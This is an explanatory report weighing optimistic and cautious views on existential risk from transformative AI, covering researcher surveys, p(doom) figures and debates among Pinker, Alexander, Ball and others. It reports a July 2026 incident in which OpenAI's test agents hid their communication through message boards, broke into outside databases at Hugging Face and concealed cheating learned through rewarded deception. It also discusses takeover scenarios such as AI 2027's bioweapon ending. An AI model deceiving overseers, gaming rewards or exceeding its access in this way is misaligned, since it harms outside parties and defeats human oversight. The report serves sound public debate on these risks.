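# Optimism or caution about transformative AI, and how temperament and motive shape judgements of the risk

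## What the disagreement is about

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several rivals are trying to build it, and informed people disagree sharply about what will happen if they succeed. Optimists expect new medicines, faster growth and higher living standards. Those who are fearful think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects (for instance, people might survive but lose all say in their future). Because no one has produced evidence that settles the matter, many on all sides of the debate suspect that people's answers depend less on evidence than on temperament, salary or politics.

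Many participants summarise their view as p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists second-hand figures ranging from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

Some of that gap is less of a disagreement than it looks, because p(doom) estimates can differ in which event they cover, by when, and on what condition. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Someone else's 10% may have no deadline and may include futures in which everyone lives but no human is in charge. In TVW's *The AI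 Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that things would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human, with current methods. Someone could agree with him and still have a low p(doom) because they expect better methods or expect that nobody will build superintelligence.

The word "catastrophe" is even looser. In an MIT study, 272 experts assessed the risk of events that would cause more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause such an event by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that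 kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasts from an earlier tournament by the same institute put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. The last two figures are compatible because they concern very different events.

### Three things called optimism

People use the word "optimism" for an estimate, a temperament and a policy. The estimate is that a catastrophe is unlikely. The temperament is a stable tendency towards hopeful feelings and judgements, about AI and probably about much else. The policy is to go ahead with development.

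An engineer can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, sleep well, and want the industry to slow down. These are consistent because how well she sleeps is a fact about her rather than about the risk. She wants a slowdown because she thinks a 10% risk is too high to accept for benefits that would still be available some years later. If she came to believe that a less careful competitor would build the same system regardless, she might want her own company to continue building it, even if her estimate and mood stayed the same.

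Real people show the same separation. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He stays at the company, but says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans are optimistic about what AI will do for science and also want its development slowed but not stopped.

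This report uses three labels for positions, each of which combines an estimate of the risk with a policy. Cautious optimism is the view that AI will probably go well if people manage the known risks, so development should continue with safeguards. Caution is the view that society should guard against serious harm before anyone has shown it to be likely. Alarm, which is not meant pejoratively here, is the view that catastrophe is likely enough to justify stopping or sharply slowing development. None of the labels implies a temperament, and whether temperament pushes people towards one of these views is an empirical question.

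### Why anyone needs a default stance

Companies must decide whether to train larger models, and governments whether to regulate AI, before the argument over its dangers is resolved. Because carrying on as before is also a decision, everyone with influence over AI acts on some default stance, the attitude and policy a person adopts while the evidence does not settle how dangerous AI is.

Even Hubinger says that current models are not an extinction threat. He worries about superintelligence, for which he says Anthropic does not yet have an alignment plan. The most direct evidence about a superintelligent system would be its behaviour, which people can observe only after somebody has built one. Until then they must reason from weaker systems, theory and analogies, all of which leave plenty of room for dispute.

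The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, on weak evidence, they may impose measures that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first, especially if AI capabilities improve suddenly.

The dilemma does not by itself favour either side. In IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, says that nobody knows how to estimate the danger, but that a 10% risk within a decade seems not unreasonable and humanity should obviously be cautious. A cautious optimist can agree that nobody knows how to estimate the danger, yet conclude that a guess is a poor reason to hold back a useful technology. Both conclusions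 also depend on how much harm would come from too much caution and how much from too little.

### What AI researchers believe

The best-known survey of opinion across the field comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from autumn 2023, when 2,778 people who had published the year before at one of six leading venues replied. The survey included a question on the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the newer figures.

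| | Autumn 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Same question, mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even odds that machines can outdo humans at every task | by 2047 | by 2042 |
| Most optimistic with faster AI progress | 38% | 34% |
| Most optimistic with the current pace | 27% | 29% |
| Most optimistic with slower progress | 35% | 34% |
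| Response rate | 15% | 10% |

The median, or middle answer, doubled from 5 to 10, but opinion probably shifted less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median that far, and the mean rose by only two points. Support for a slowdown hardly changed, although support for "much slower" progress grew from 5% to 9%.

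The 2023 answers also show that these researchers don't fit neatly on a single line from optimist to pessimist. About 68% thought good outcomes from machines of human level or above were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Researchers who see a substantial risk also don't always want slower progress. In the 2024 round, 51% gave a chance of 10% or more to extinction or disempowerment, but only 34% preferred slower progress. Even if all of that 34% had given a chance of 10% or more, about a third of those who did so would still not favour slowing down.

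For the University College London survey *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) polled more than 4,000 researchers. They suspected that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and wanted to see whether those voices were representative. Of the researchers polled, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw the two as about equal, and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio.

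The two surveys are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something nearer. AI Impacts found the same order of concern in 2024, when 83% of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern and only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Still, it is odd for someone to give extinction a 10% chance and not think of it when asked what worries them most. Perhaps some respondents give the number when asked but do not act on it. Or perhaps they regard extinction as too remote or speculative to count as a worry. The surveys do not provide enough information to tell these explanations apart.

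In a more recent survey, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models, and a further 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Support for restraint appears much higher than in 2024, but the sample is tiny, the questions differ, and people who felt strongly that autumn may have been more likely to answer.

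The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

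### How far to trust the numbers

Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The AI Impacts samples are far broader, and Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting only people who were worried. They checked for response bias and found none that would change the results much. Even so, nine in ten of those contacted in 2024 did not reply. The sample probably also contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants.

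The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that the framing of the extinction questions inflates the danger. The data give some support to a more modest version of this complaint. In 2023 one random group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance of the same outcome specifically through human inability to control AI. A narrower event cannot be more probable than the wider one that contains it, so at least one of these medians is not a considered probability. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the question included example odds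 of other rare events.

The results change again when people repeat them. On TVW, Scher summarised the AI Impacts result as a median 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". The question was not conditional on continued building, and it covered outcomes in which humans survive without power as well as extinction.

The surveys are decent evidence about what researchers believe. They show that serious concern extends well beyond a few loud insiders, and that it exists alongside a good deal of hope and no agreement on pace. They are weak evidence about the danger itself, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that expertise in AI research does not make someone an expert in forecasting. The surveys also can't distinguish a researcher who reached "10%" through an argument from one who reached it through a mood.

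### The camps and the events of autumn 2026

Texas Public Radio's guide *The AI safety debate is confusing* distinguishes several camps. Effective accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, and the "tech right" adds that the United States must beat China and that regulation would get in the way. People whom the guide calls safetyists, including Hinton, warn of catastrophe and call for regulation. Effective altruists, a movement concerned with humanity's long-term welfare, share much of that fear and fund research on the risk. AI ethicists such as Timnit Gebru think talk of extinction distracts from bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, while the "AI as a normal technology" camp rejects both utopian and dystopian stories. Alliances depend more on which policies people want than on how likely they think catastrophe is. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the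 AI ethicists both play down extinction, but he campaigns against the sort of accountability they want. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared together in September to demand restrictions, though they disagreed about which.

That month the dispute reached the general public. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also told CNN that today's models carry no risk of extinction. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger. According to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s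 human extinction warning* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The economics newsletter Noahpinion asked why Coxon's resignation drew so much attention when Hinton had left Google over similar fears in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024. It suggested that recent events, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July, had made people more receptive. That seems plausible, since Coxon's belief that AI might kill everyone was not new, and surveys had already shown that many researchers took the possibility seriously.

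On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind, soon agreed. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Trump administration had already responded to such proposals by saying that the United States cannot pause because China will not. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement between companies and countries might be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about one half, objected that the companies exaggerate how hard it is to coordinate and that any of them could simply stop.

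## The case for cautious optimism

Sceptics also responded to the alarm of September 2026. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on whether AI threatens human survival. Pinker declined because he thinks such debates reward zingers and are no way to find out what is true. He made his case in writing instead, first in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and then in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The essay opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write. In that ending, a superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an impediment.

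Pinker calls most such scenarios preposterous, but according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). He wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control. Cautious optimists generally hold some version of these views, though for different reasons.

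### Is intelligence a kind of power?

People who fear superintelligence often picture intelligence as a scale running from animals through dull and clever humans to machines, with power over the world rising along it. Pinker denies that such a scale exists. In a passage that Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If so, nobody can extend the scale upwards to a mind that knows everything.

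Alexander replies that "more intelligent" is clear enough for his purposes. OpenAI's GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 at practically everything, including skills that nobody specifically trained it in. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering. Biologists have found comparable general factors in rats, primates and birds. He also recalls a 2017 spoof paper that claimed to prove machines can never be larger than humans, because size has many dimensions and a snake is long without being tall. Although size is a loose concept, we can still say that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

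Alexander has the stronger argument on this point. Machines can have strange gaps, as current models do, even if one factor explains most of the variation. But if their general ability keeps rising, they should eventually surpass people even at the things they are relatively bad at.

Pinker's point about observation and experiment holds up better. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, develops it in his 2026 essay *2023*. Ball expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade. But he defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data, which is no substitute for having the data. He thinks a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would not invent modern science. Nor could any mind work out from a map of a dry planet exactly where its rivers and lakes would be fifty years after rain began.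 The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can reach the result faster than the process itself.

Much useful knowledge is also hidden or scattered. No single employee of the chipmaker TSMC knows everything involved in making its chips, and much of that knowledge has never been written down. An AI trying to take over the world would therefore need capital, experiments and other people's secrets, and it would have to deal successfully with systems it could not predict. Ball thinks these requirements together would stop it, even without built-in safeguards.

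Ball is unusually clear about what would change his conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, has described a superintelligence that designs a strand of genetic material, uses it to build molecular machines, and takes over. Ball says he too would support a ban if he believed an AI could go from today's knowledge to working nanotechnology overnight.

In the best reply to the essay, a reader comments beneath it that predicting every river on a planet is far harder than seizing power, which human dictators have managed without any special foresight. The AI in *AI 2027* wins through politicking, industrial expansion and bioweapons. If AI systems could do every economically useful job, including building the machines that make chips, they could keep themselves running without people. The reader concludes that Ball must be assuming AI will stall before that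 point, and that he ought to say which jobs it will remain unable to do.

This reply seems right. Ball's examples count against an omniscient machine, but a machine could know much less and still be dangerous. He also campaigns for automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments in parallel, which would ease the bottleneck his argument relies on. His argument does make a sudden takeover less plausible, and people have more chances to notice what an AI is doing if it has to run experiments and raise money.

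### Diminishing returns

The political writer Richard Hanania argued in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023) that machines might become far more intelligent than people and gain little from it. The title refers to the Chinese Communist Party and a thought experiment about an AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023) reproduces his main example. Asked how the United States could bring democracy to China, someone with an IQ of 120 would give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would add anything. If world domination is a similar problem, a superintelligence might be hardly better at it than a capable politician.

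The newsletter From the New World applies a similar idea to research. It argues that useful discoveries have eventually become rare in every major field, so AI should follow an S-curve, improving rapidly and then reaching a plateau. Alexander agrees that progress will level off one day. He objects that nobody has given a good reason to expect the plateau just below human ability rather than far above it, and that the history of physics or chemistry doesn't provide one.

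Diminishing returns can also still be decisive in a contest, where the outcome depends on the gap between the players. Each improvement to a chess program may add less than the one before, yet a program on a phone now beats the world champion. Hanania's examples, such as predicting GDP in 2250, have no opponent and are so hard that everyone fails.

Hanania was new to the subject and had asked readers to tell him where he was wrong. When he published a selection of their comments, he treated as most important the objection that an AI might simply kill people or threaten to, rather than work its way to power through normal politics as he had imagined. Releasing a pathogen doesn't require the cooperation of millions, as governing China does. He later wrote that conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson, both sceptics of doom, had shifted his views quite a bit. His argument remains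 a good reason to doubt that a machine could talk or scheme its way to control of a large state, but it offers little reassurance about biological weapons.

### How fast technology spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus more on how quickly people put AI to use than on how intelligent it becomes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they distinguish four stages, each with its own limit on speed: the invention of a method, the development of products, individuals' decisions to use them, and the slow reorganisation of firms and institutions that brings most of the economic benefit. Factory owners took nearly forty years to gain much from electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, regulation and ordinary caution slow adoption further.

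They conclude that society will have decades to find and correct faults, and that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover. They also argue that since people can use AI too, the proper comparison is between AI acting alone and people working with it, rather than the usual one between AI and unaided humans.

The word "normal" has misled some readers. Ball takes it to mean that AI fits the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, which developed in wild and unpredictable ways but left people with influence over the result. He reads it as a rejection of the idea that a system will one day appear whose mere existence transforms the world before anyone can respond.

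A slow rollout protects hospitals and power grids from models that nobody has yet connected to them. It gives less protection against a model inside the company that built it, because that model can cause harm before any customer adopts it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during an OpenAI test. And if AI companies can use their models to develop better ones, progress in the laboratory can continue even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly.

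Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded part of this. In November 2025 they published a statement of common ground with Daniel Kokotajlo and others from the *AI 2027* team. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, roughly a system that can do everything people can do. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future, and that nobody has solved alignment. Their main remaining dispute is how soon such systems will arrive. The argument from slow diffusion is sound for the systems it describes, but it cannot show that different kinds of systems won't be built.

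### Tracing the path to catastrophe

Many optimists become more optimistic when they ask exactly how AI would kill everyone. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reports Pinker's complaint that believers in the threat begin with a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". The complaint rests on how probabilities multiply. If a catastrophe requires ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 60% a step, it is 0.6%.

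The calculation changes if several routes lead to the same outcome. With five independent routes of ten steps each, the chance that at least one is completed is 3% if each step has a 60% chance of happening, and 43% if each has an 80% chance. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the guesses one puts in. Good outcomes also require several steps, since companies must notice each fault, fix it, and not release the model too early. So the length of a story is a good reason to distrust that particular story, but it is a poor guide to the total risk.

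Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at the research organisation RAND, says that forecasts of extinction are better understood as prophecies, because they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. He and his colleagues looked at three possible means of extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). The L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) stresses their finding that anyone trying to cause extinction would have to overcome major constraints. But the researchers could not rule extinction out. Vermeer's objection applies equally to confident forecasts that all will be well.

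Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones, think the fixation on extinction is a mistake. They point out that RAND dismissed nuclear extinction only because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though there are enough to kill hundreds of millions or even billions. RAND considered extinction plausible if an AI secretly manufactured powerful greenhouse gases. The writers find it odd to assume that an AI could commandeer factories to make gases but not warheads. It is odd, but RAND could as easily have underestimated the risk from warheads as overestimated the risk from gases.

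Breakthrough's writers also argue, more constructively, that new risks usually resemble old ones, so the remedies are close at hand. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's agents communicated secretly through message boards, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The writers attribute this to learned behaviour, though many observers saw it as a sign that the machines had intentions of their own. Undetected cheating had earned rewards during training, so the models learned both to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a badly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off its standard safeguards. The writers argue that better training and containment would address all of this. They compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and say there is no clear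 evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

Their explanation of what happened is persuasive but less reassuring than they suggest. A researcher could accept all of it and still be worried, because if training rewards deception that goes unnoticed, more capable models may learn deception that is harder to notice. The attack also reached a real company outside the test, whereas a prototype aircraft's failures are supposed to stay within its testing.

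Breakthrough's writers also object that "misalignment" is incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an order not to hack. This objection can be answered with a distinction from Ball's essay. He separates the technical problem of getting a model to hold to any given set of values from the problems of choosing those values and deciding who gets to choose them. Both models have failed, but they need different remedies, because the first has the wrong values and the second did not hold to the values its makers intended.

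Ball is hopeful about the technical problem. He thinks language models are easier to align than humans, and that customers will pay for alignment because they can't hand serious work to a system whose judgement they don't trust. He likens alignment to a car's powertrain rather than its airbags, because the product doesn't work without it. This gives AI an advantage over polluting industries, where safety is mostly a cost. However, customers can pay only for the good behaviour they can observe, and the Hugging Face agents had learned to look honest. Ball admits that no one knows how well current methods will work on much more capable models, especially once society can't easily switch them off.

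Some sceptics go further, such as the entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he puts extinction by AI on a par with aliens landing tomorrow, and blames science fiction for the fear. The comparison is flawed because several large companies are trying to build transformative AI.

### What delay would cost

Optimists also argue that holding AI back is itself dangerous. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and see which sounds more plausible. A model that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, perhaps even a universal one. Pandemics, runaway climate change, asteroid strikes and the collapse of food supply chains would threaten people even without AI, and a ban on advanced systems might take away the best tools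 against them. Delay also means that people die without treatments AI would have found, and slower growth keeps people poor for longer.

Any case for a slowdown must count these losses, but two things reduce them. First, a technology that helps attackers and defenders equally may still favour the attackers for a while, because viruses spread by themselves, while vaccines need trials, factories and people willing to take them. Second, some of the optimist's arguments in this section weaken others. If experiments and institutions hold AI back as much as Ball, Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they will also hold back cures, and hospitals would still be years from making full use of existing models while companies paused work on new ones.

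### The record of failed prophecies

Most predictions of disaster have been wrong, which may be the most common reason people dismiss new ones. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted, because crop yields grew faster than the population. The economist Julian Simon believed that human ingenuity would keep making resources more plentiful, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it.

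Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, and they would pay him if it had fallen. The world's population grew by about 800 million in those ten years, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

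Optimists often cite this bet, and it deserves the attention because both men staked money on a precise claim. But Simon was also lucky. Economists later checked other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won the bet in more than half of them. Metal prices are also weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

In AI, for example, OpenAI declined in February 2019 to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model weak by later standards, because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November, and nothing terrible happened. People who remember this have some reason to discount the next warning from an AI lab.

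Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough number for the discount. If something has never happened in *n* trials, the rule estimates the chance that it will happen in the next as 1/(*n* + 2). After a hundred failed prophecies of doom, the next would have about a 1% chance of coming true. That is far below Alexander's estimate, which Pinker gives as between one in five and one in three, but far above any risk of death that regulators would tolerate in an airliner. The rule assumes that the trials are alike, so the 1% figure is only as reliable as the comparison between past forecasts, such as those of famine, and forecasts of doom from a new kind of mind.

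Another problem with counting failed predictions of disaster is that some fail because people act on them. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the worst of the predicted damage never happened. A list of disasters that didn't happen therefore includes both false alarms and disasters that people prevented, and only the false alarms are evidence for ignoring the next warning.

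Alexander attacked this style of reasoning in a 2022 essay, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. He imagines a security guard at a shop that is almost never robbed. Whenever the guard hears a noise, he tells himself that it is the wind, and he is right 99.9% of the time. The owner could replace him with a rock that has "There are no robbers" written on it. The rock would be right just as often, but it would be useless during the rare robbery that the guard was hired to stop.

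Alexander tells similar stories about a doctor who reassures every patient and about volcano experts on an island. The experts who always say that the volcano is quiet have better records than those who study the signs and occasionally worry. If the island's ruler promotes people by their records, she ends up with advisers who always say the volcano is quiet, and she learns nothing about the volcano from their agreement.

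This shows that a sceptic can have a good record without ever looking at the evidence. It doesn't show that he is wrong this time. Someone who predicted catastrophe with every new model would also be ignoring the evidence, and would have a worse record. One way to tell whether a sceptic is weighing the evidence is to ask what would convince him that the danger is real. Ball can answer that question, but many who simply list failed predictions cannot.

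A separate objection applies only to predictions of extinction. A famine leaves survivors who can record that the prediction came true, but nobody would be here to record an extinction. Any civilisation that looks back over its history will find that it has survived so far, whether it was safe or merely lucky. The likelihood ratio (how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false) is therefore one, so observers can't use their own survival as evidence for either hypothesis. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

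Philosophers disagree about how much human survival reveals about past risks, given that no one could have observed human extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but his survival is still evidence that the marksmen meant to miss, because it is much more likely if they did. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival over thousands of years is at least some evidence that the dangers of those years were small, though it is weaker evidence about dangers that did not yet exist.

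The survivorship objection therefore defeats, or at least greatly weakens, the argument that humanity will avoid extinction because it "has always pulled through". It does not affect the Ehrlich story, because everyone would have known if Ehrlich had been right. People who predict social collapse do tend to underestimate how well others adapt, and that is a fair reason to lower one's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that arrives slowly enough for people to respond. It is a much weaker reason when the catastrophe would arrive quickly or kill everybody, as it would in some AI scenarios.

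### Optimism as a way of working

The philosopher Karl Popper held that optimism is a duty. He thought the future is open and people's actions help decide it, so they should work for a better world instead of prophesying a worse one. This duty does not require them to expect good news. The physicist David Deutsch gives the idea a more theoretical basis in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that the right knowledge can solve any problem that the laws of physics allow people to solve, so all evils come from a lack of knowledge. Deutsch distinguishes this view from blind optimism, or carrying on as if nothing bad could happen.

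Ball uses Popper's word, "duty", for techno-optimism, which he describes as less a point of view than something people owe to their ancestors and descendants. The writer Sebastian Mallaby makes a similar point more loosely in Mounk's interview *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Asked why the founders of AI companies build something they fear, he answers that they are like everyone else. In his view, people have always been both excited and scared by technology, and would still live in caves if they had not accepted the risk.

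None of this supports a low estimate of the danger. A problem can be solvable without anyone solving it in time. Deutsch's principle implies that safe superintelligence is possible, given enough knowledge, and a supporter of a long pause could agree and propose using the pause to acquire that knowledge. Deutsch's optimism also depends on people being able to make mistakes and learn from them. People could do that with past technologies, though sometimes only after terrible harm, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that caused extinction.

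Confidence sometimes improves the odds of success. William James described a climber who can escape only by leaping over a chasm, and who is more likely to make the leap if he believes he can. Similarly, an engineer who thinks alignment is hopeless will probably not work on it, so it makes sense for her to adopt the working assumption that she can succeed. But her confidence will not make an unsafe model safe, and it could lead her to check the model less carefully. This sort of optimism is a reason to keep working on the problem, but it is not evidence about how likely the work is to succeed, and it gives a company no basis for deciding whether to release a model.

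### Where caution drops out

Some optimists reject such hesitation. Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He listed existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he regards as enemies. Effective accelerationists broadly agree with him. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in early 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with doomsday stories. In *AI #156 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists Huang among those not worried about AI killing everyone.

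The cautious optimist's forecast depends on people managing the known risks. If they don't, she expects worse results and may support restraint. Andreessen's argument has no such condition. He treats every restraint as a harm, so almost nothing people could discover about the models would justify one. Ball makes the same distinction when he criticises an "anti-doom" crowd that denies nearly any risk it finds exotic, especially one that might give developers a responsibility. He himself thinks malicious use of AI could be catastrophic.

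Not everyone who dismisses the risk of extinction is optimistic about AI. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. But he also says that AI is already doing harm and that end-of-the-world fantasies have made matters worse.

### Optimists who changed their minds

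Pinker has conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. IT之家 also reports him saying that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it. The first concession weakens his claims about what AI will not be able to do, though the need for experiment remains. The second may be more important, because his optimism assumes that sensible people will apply sensible safeguards. He can still argue for regulators and courts to restrain the companies, but his forecast then depends on whether they do, and nothing in the nature of intelligence guarantees that they will.

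Dario Amodei has gone further and changed his policy. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. The essay reaches that estimate even after considering how slow experiments, missing data, human institutions and the laws of physics would bring diminishing returns to intelligence. Amodei always took the dangers seriously, and in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Yet as late as January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he dismissed a halt to AI development, or even a substantial slowdown, as untenable.

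*We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September call for a slowdown, came eight months later. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies must improve their models slowly enough for prevention to keep up. His two reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the prospect that AI will soon improve itself without human help. He proposed a three-step plan, with ways to check that every company kept to the agreed pace. He still wanted the benefits he had described in 2024.

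His change of policy is consistent with cautious optimism, because his support for development had depended on safety work keeping up, and he came to believe that it was falling behind. Self-improvement would also remove much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, at least inside the laboratory. Breakthrough attributed the same attack to bad training and a leaky test environment, which engineers know how to fix. Amodei could agree with Breakthrough on every detail of what the agents did in July and still disagree about whether engineers can fix the next such failure before a more capable model exploits it.

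## The case for caution and for alarm

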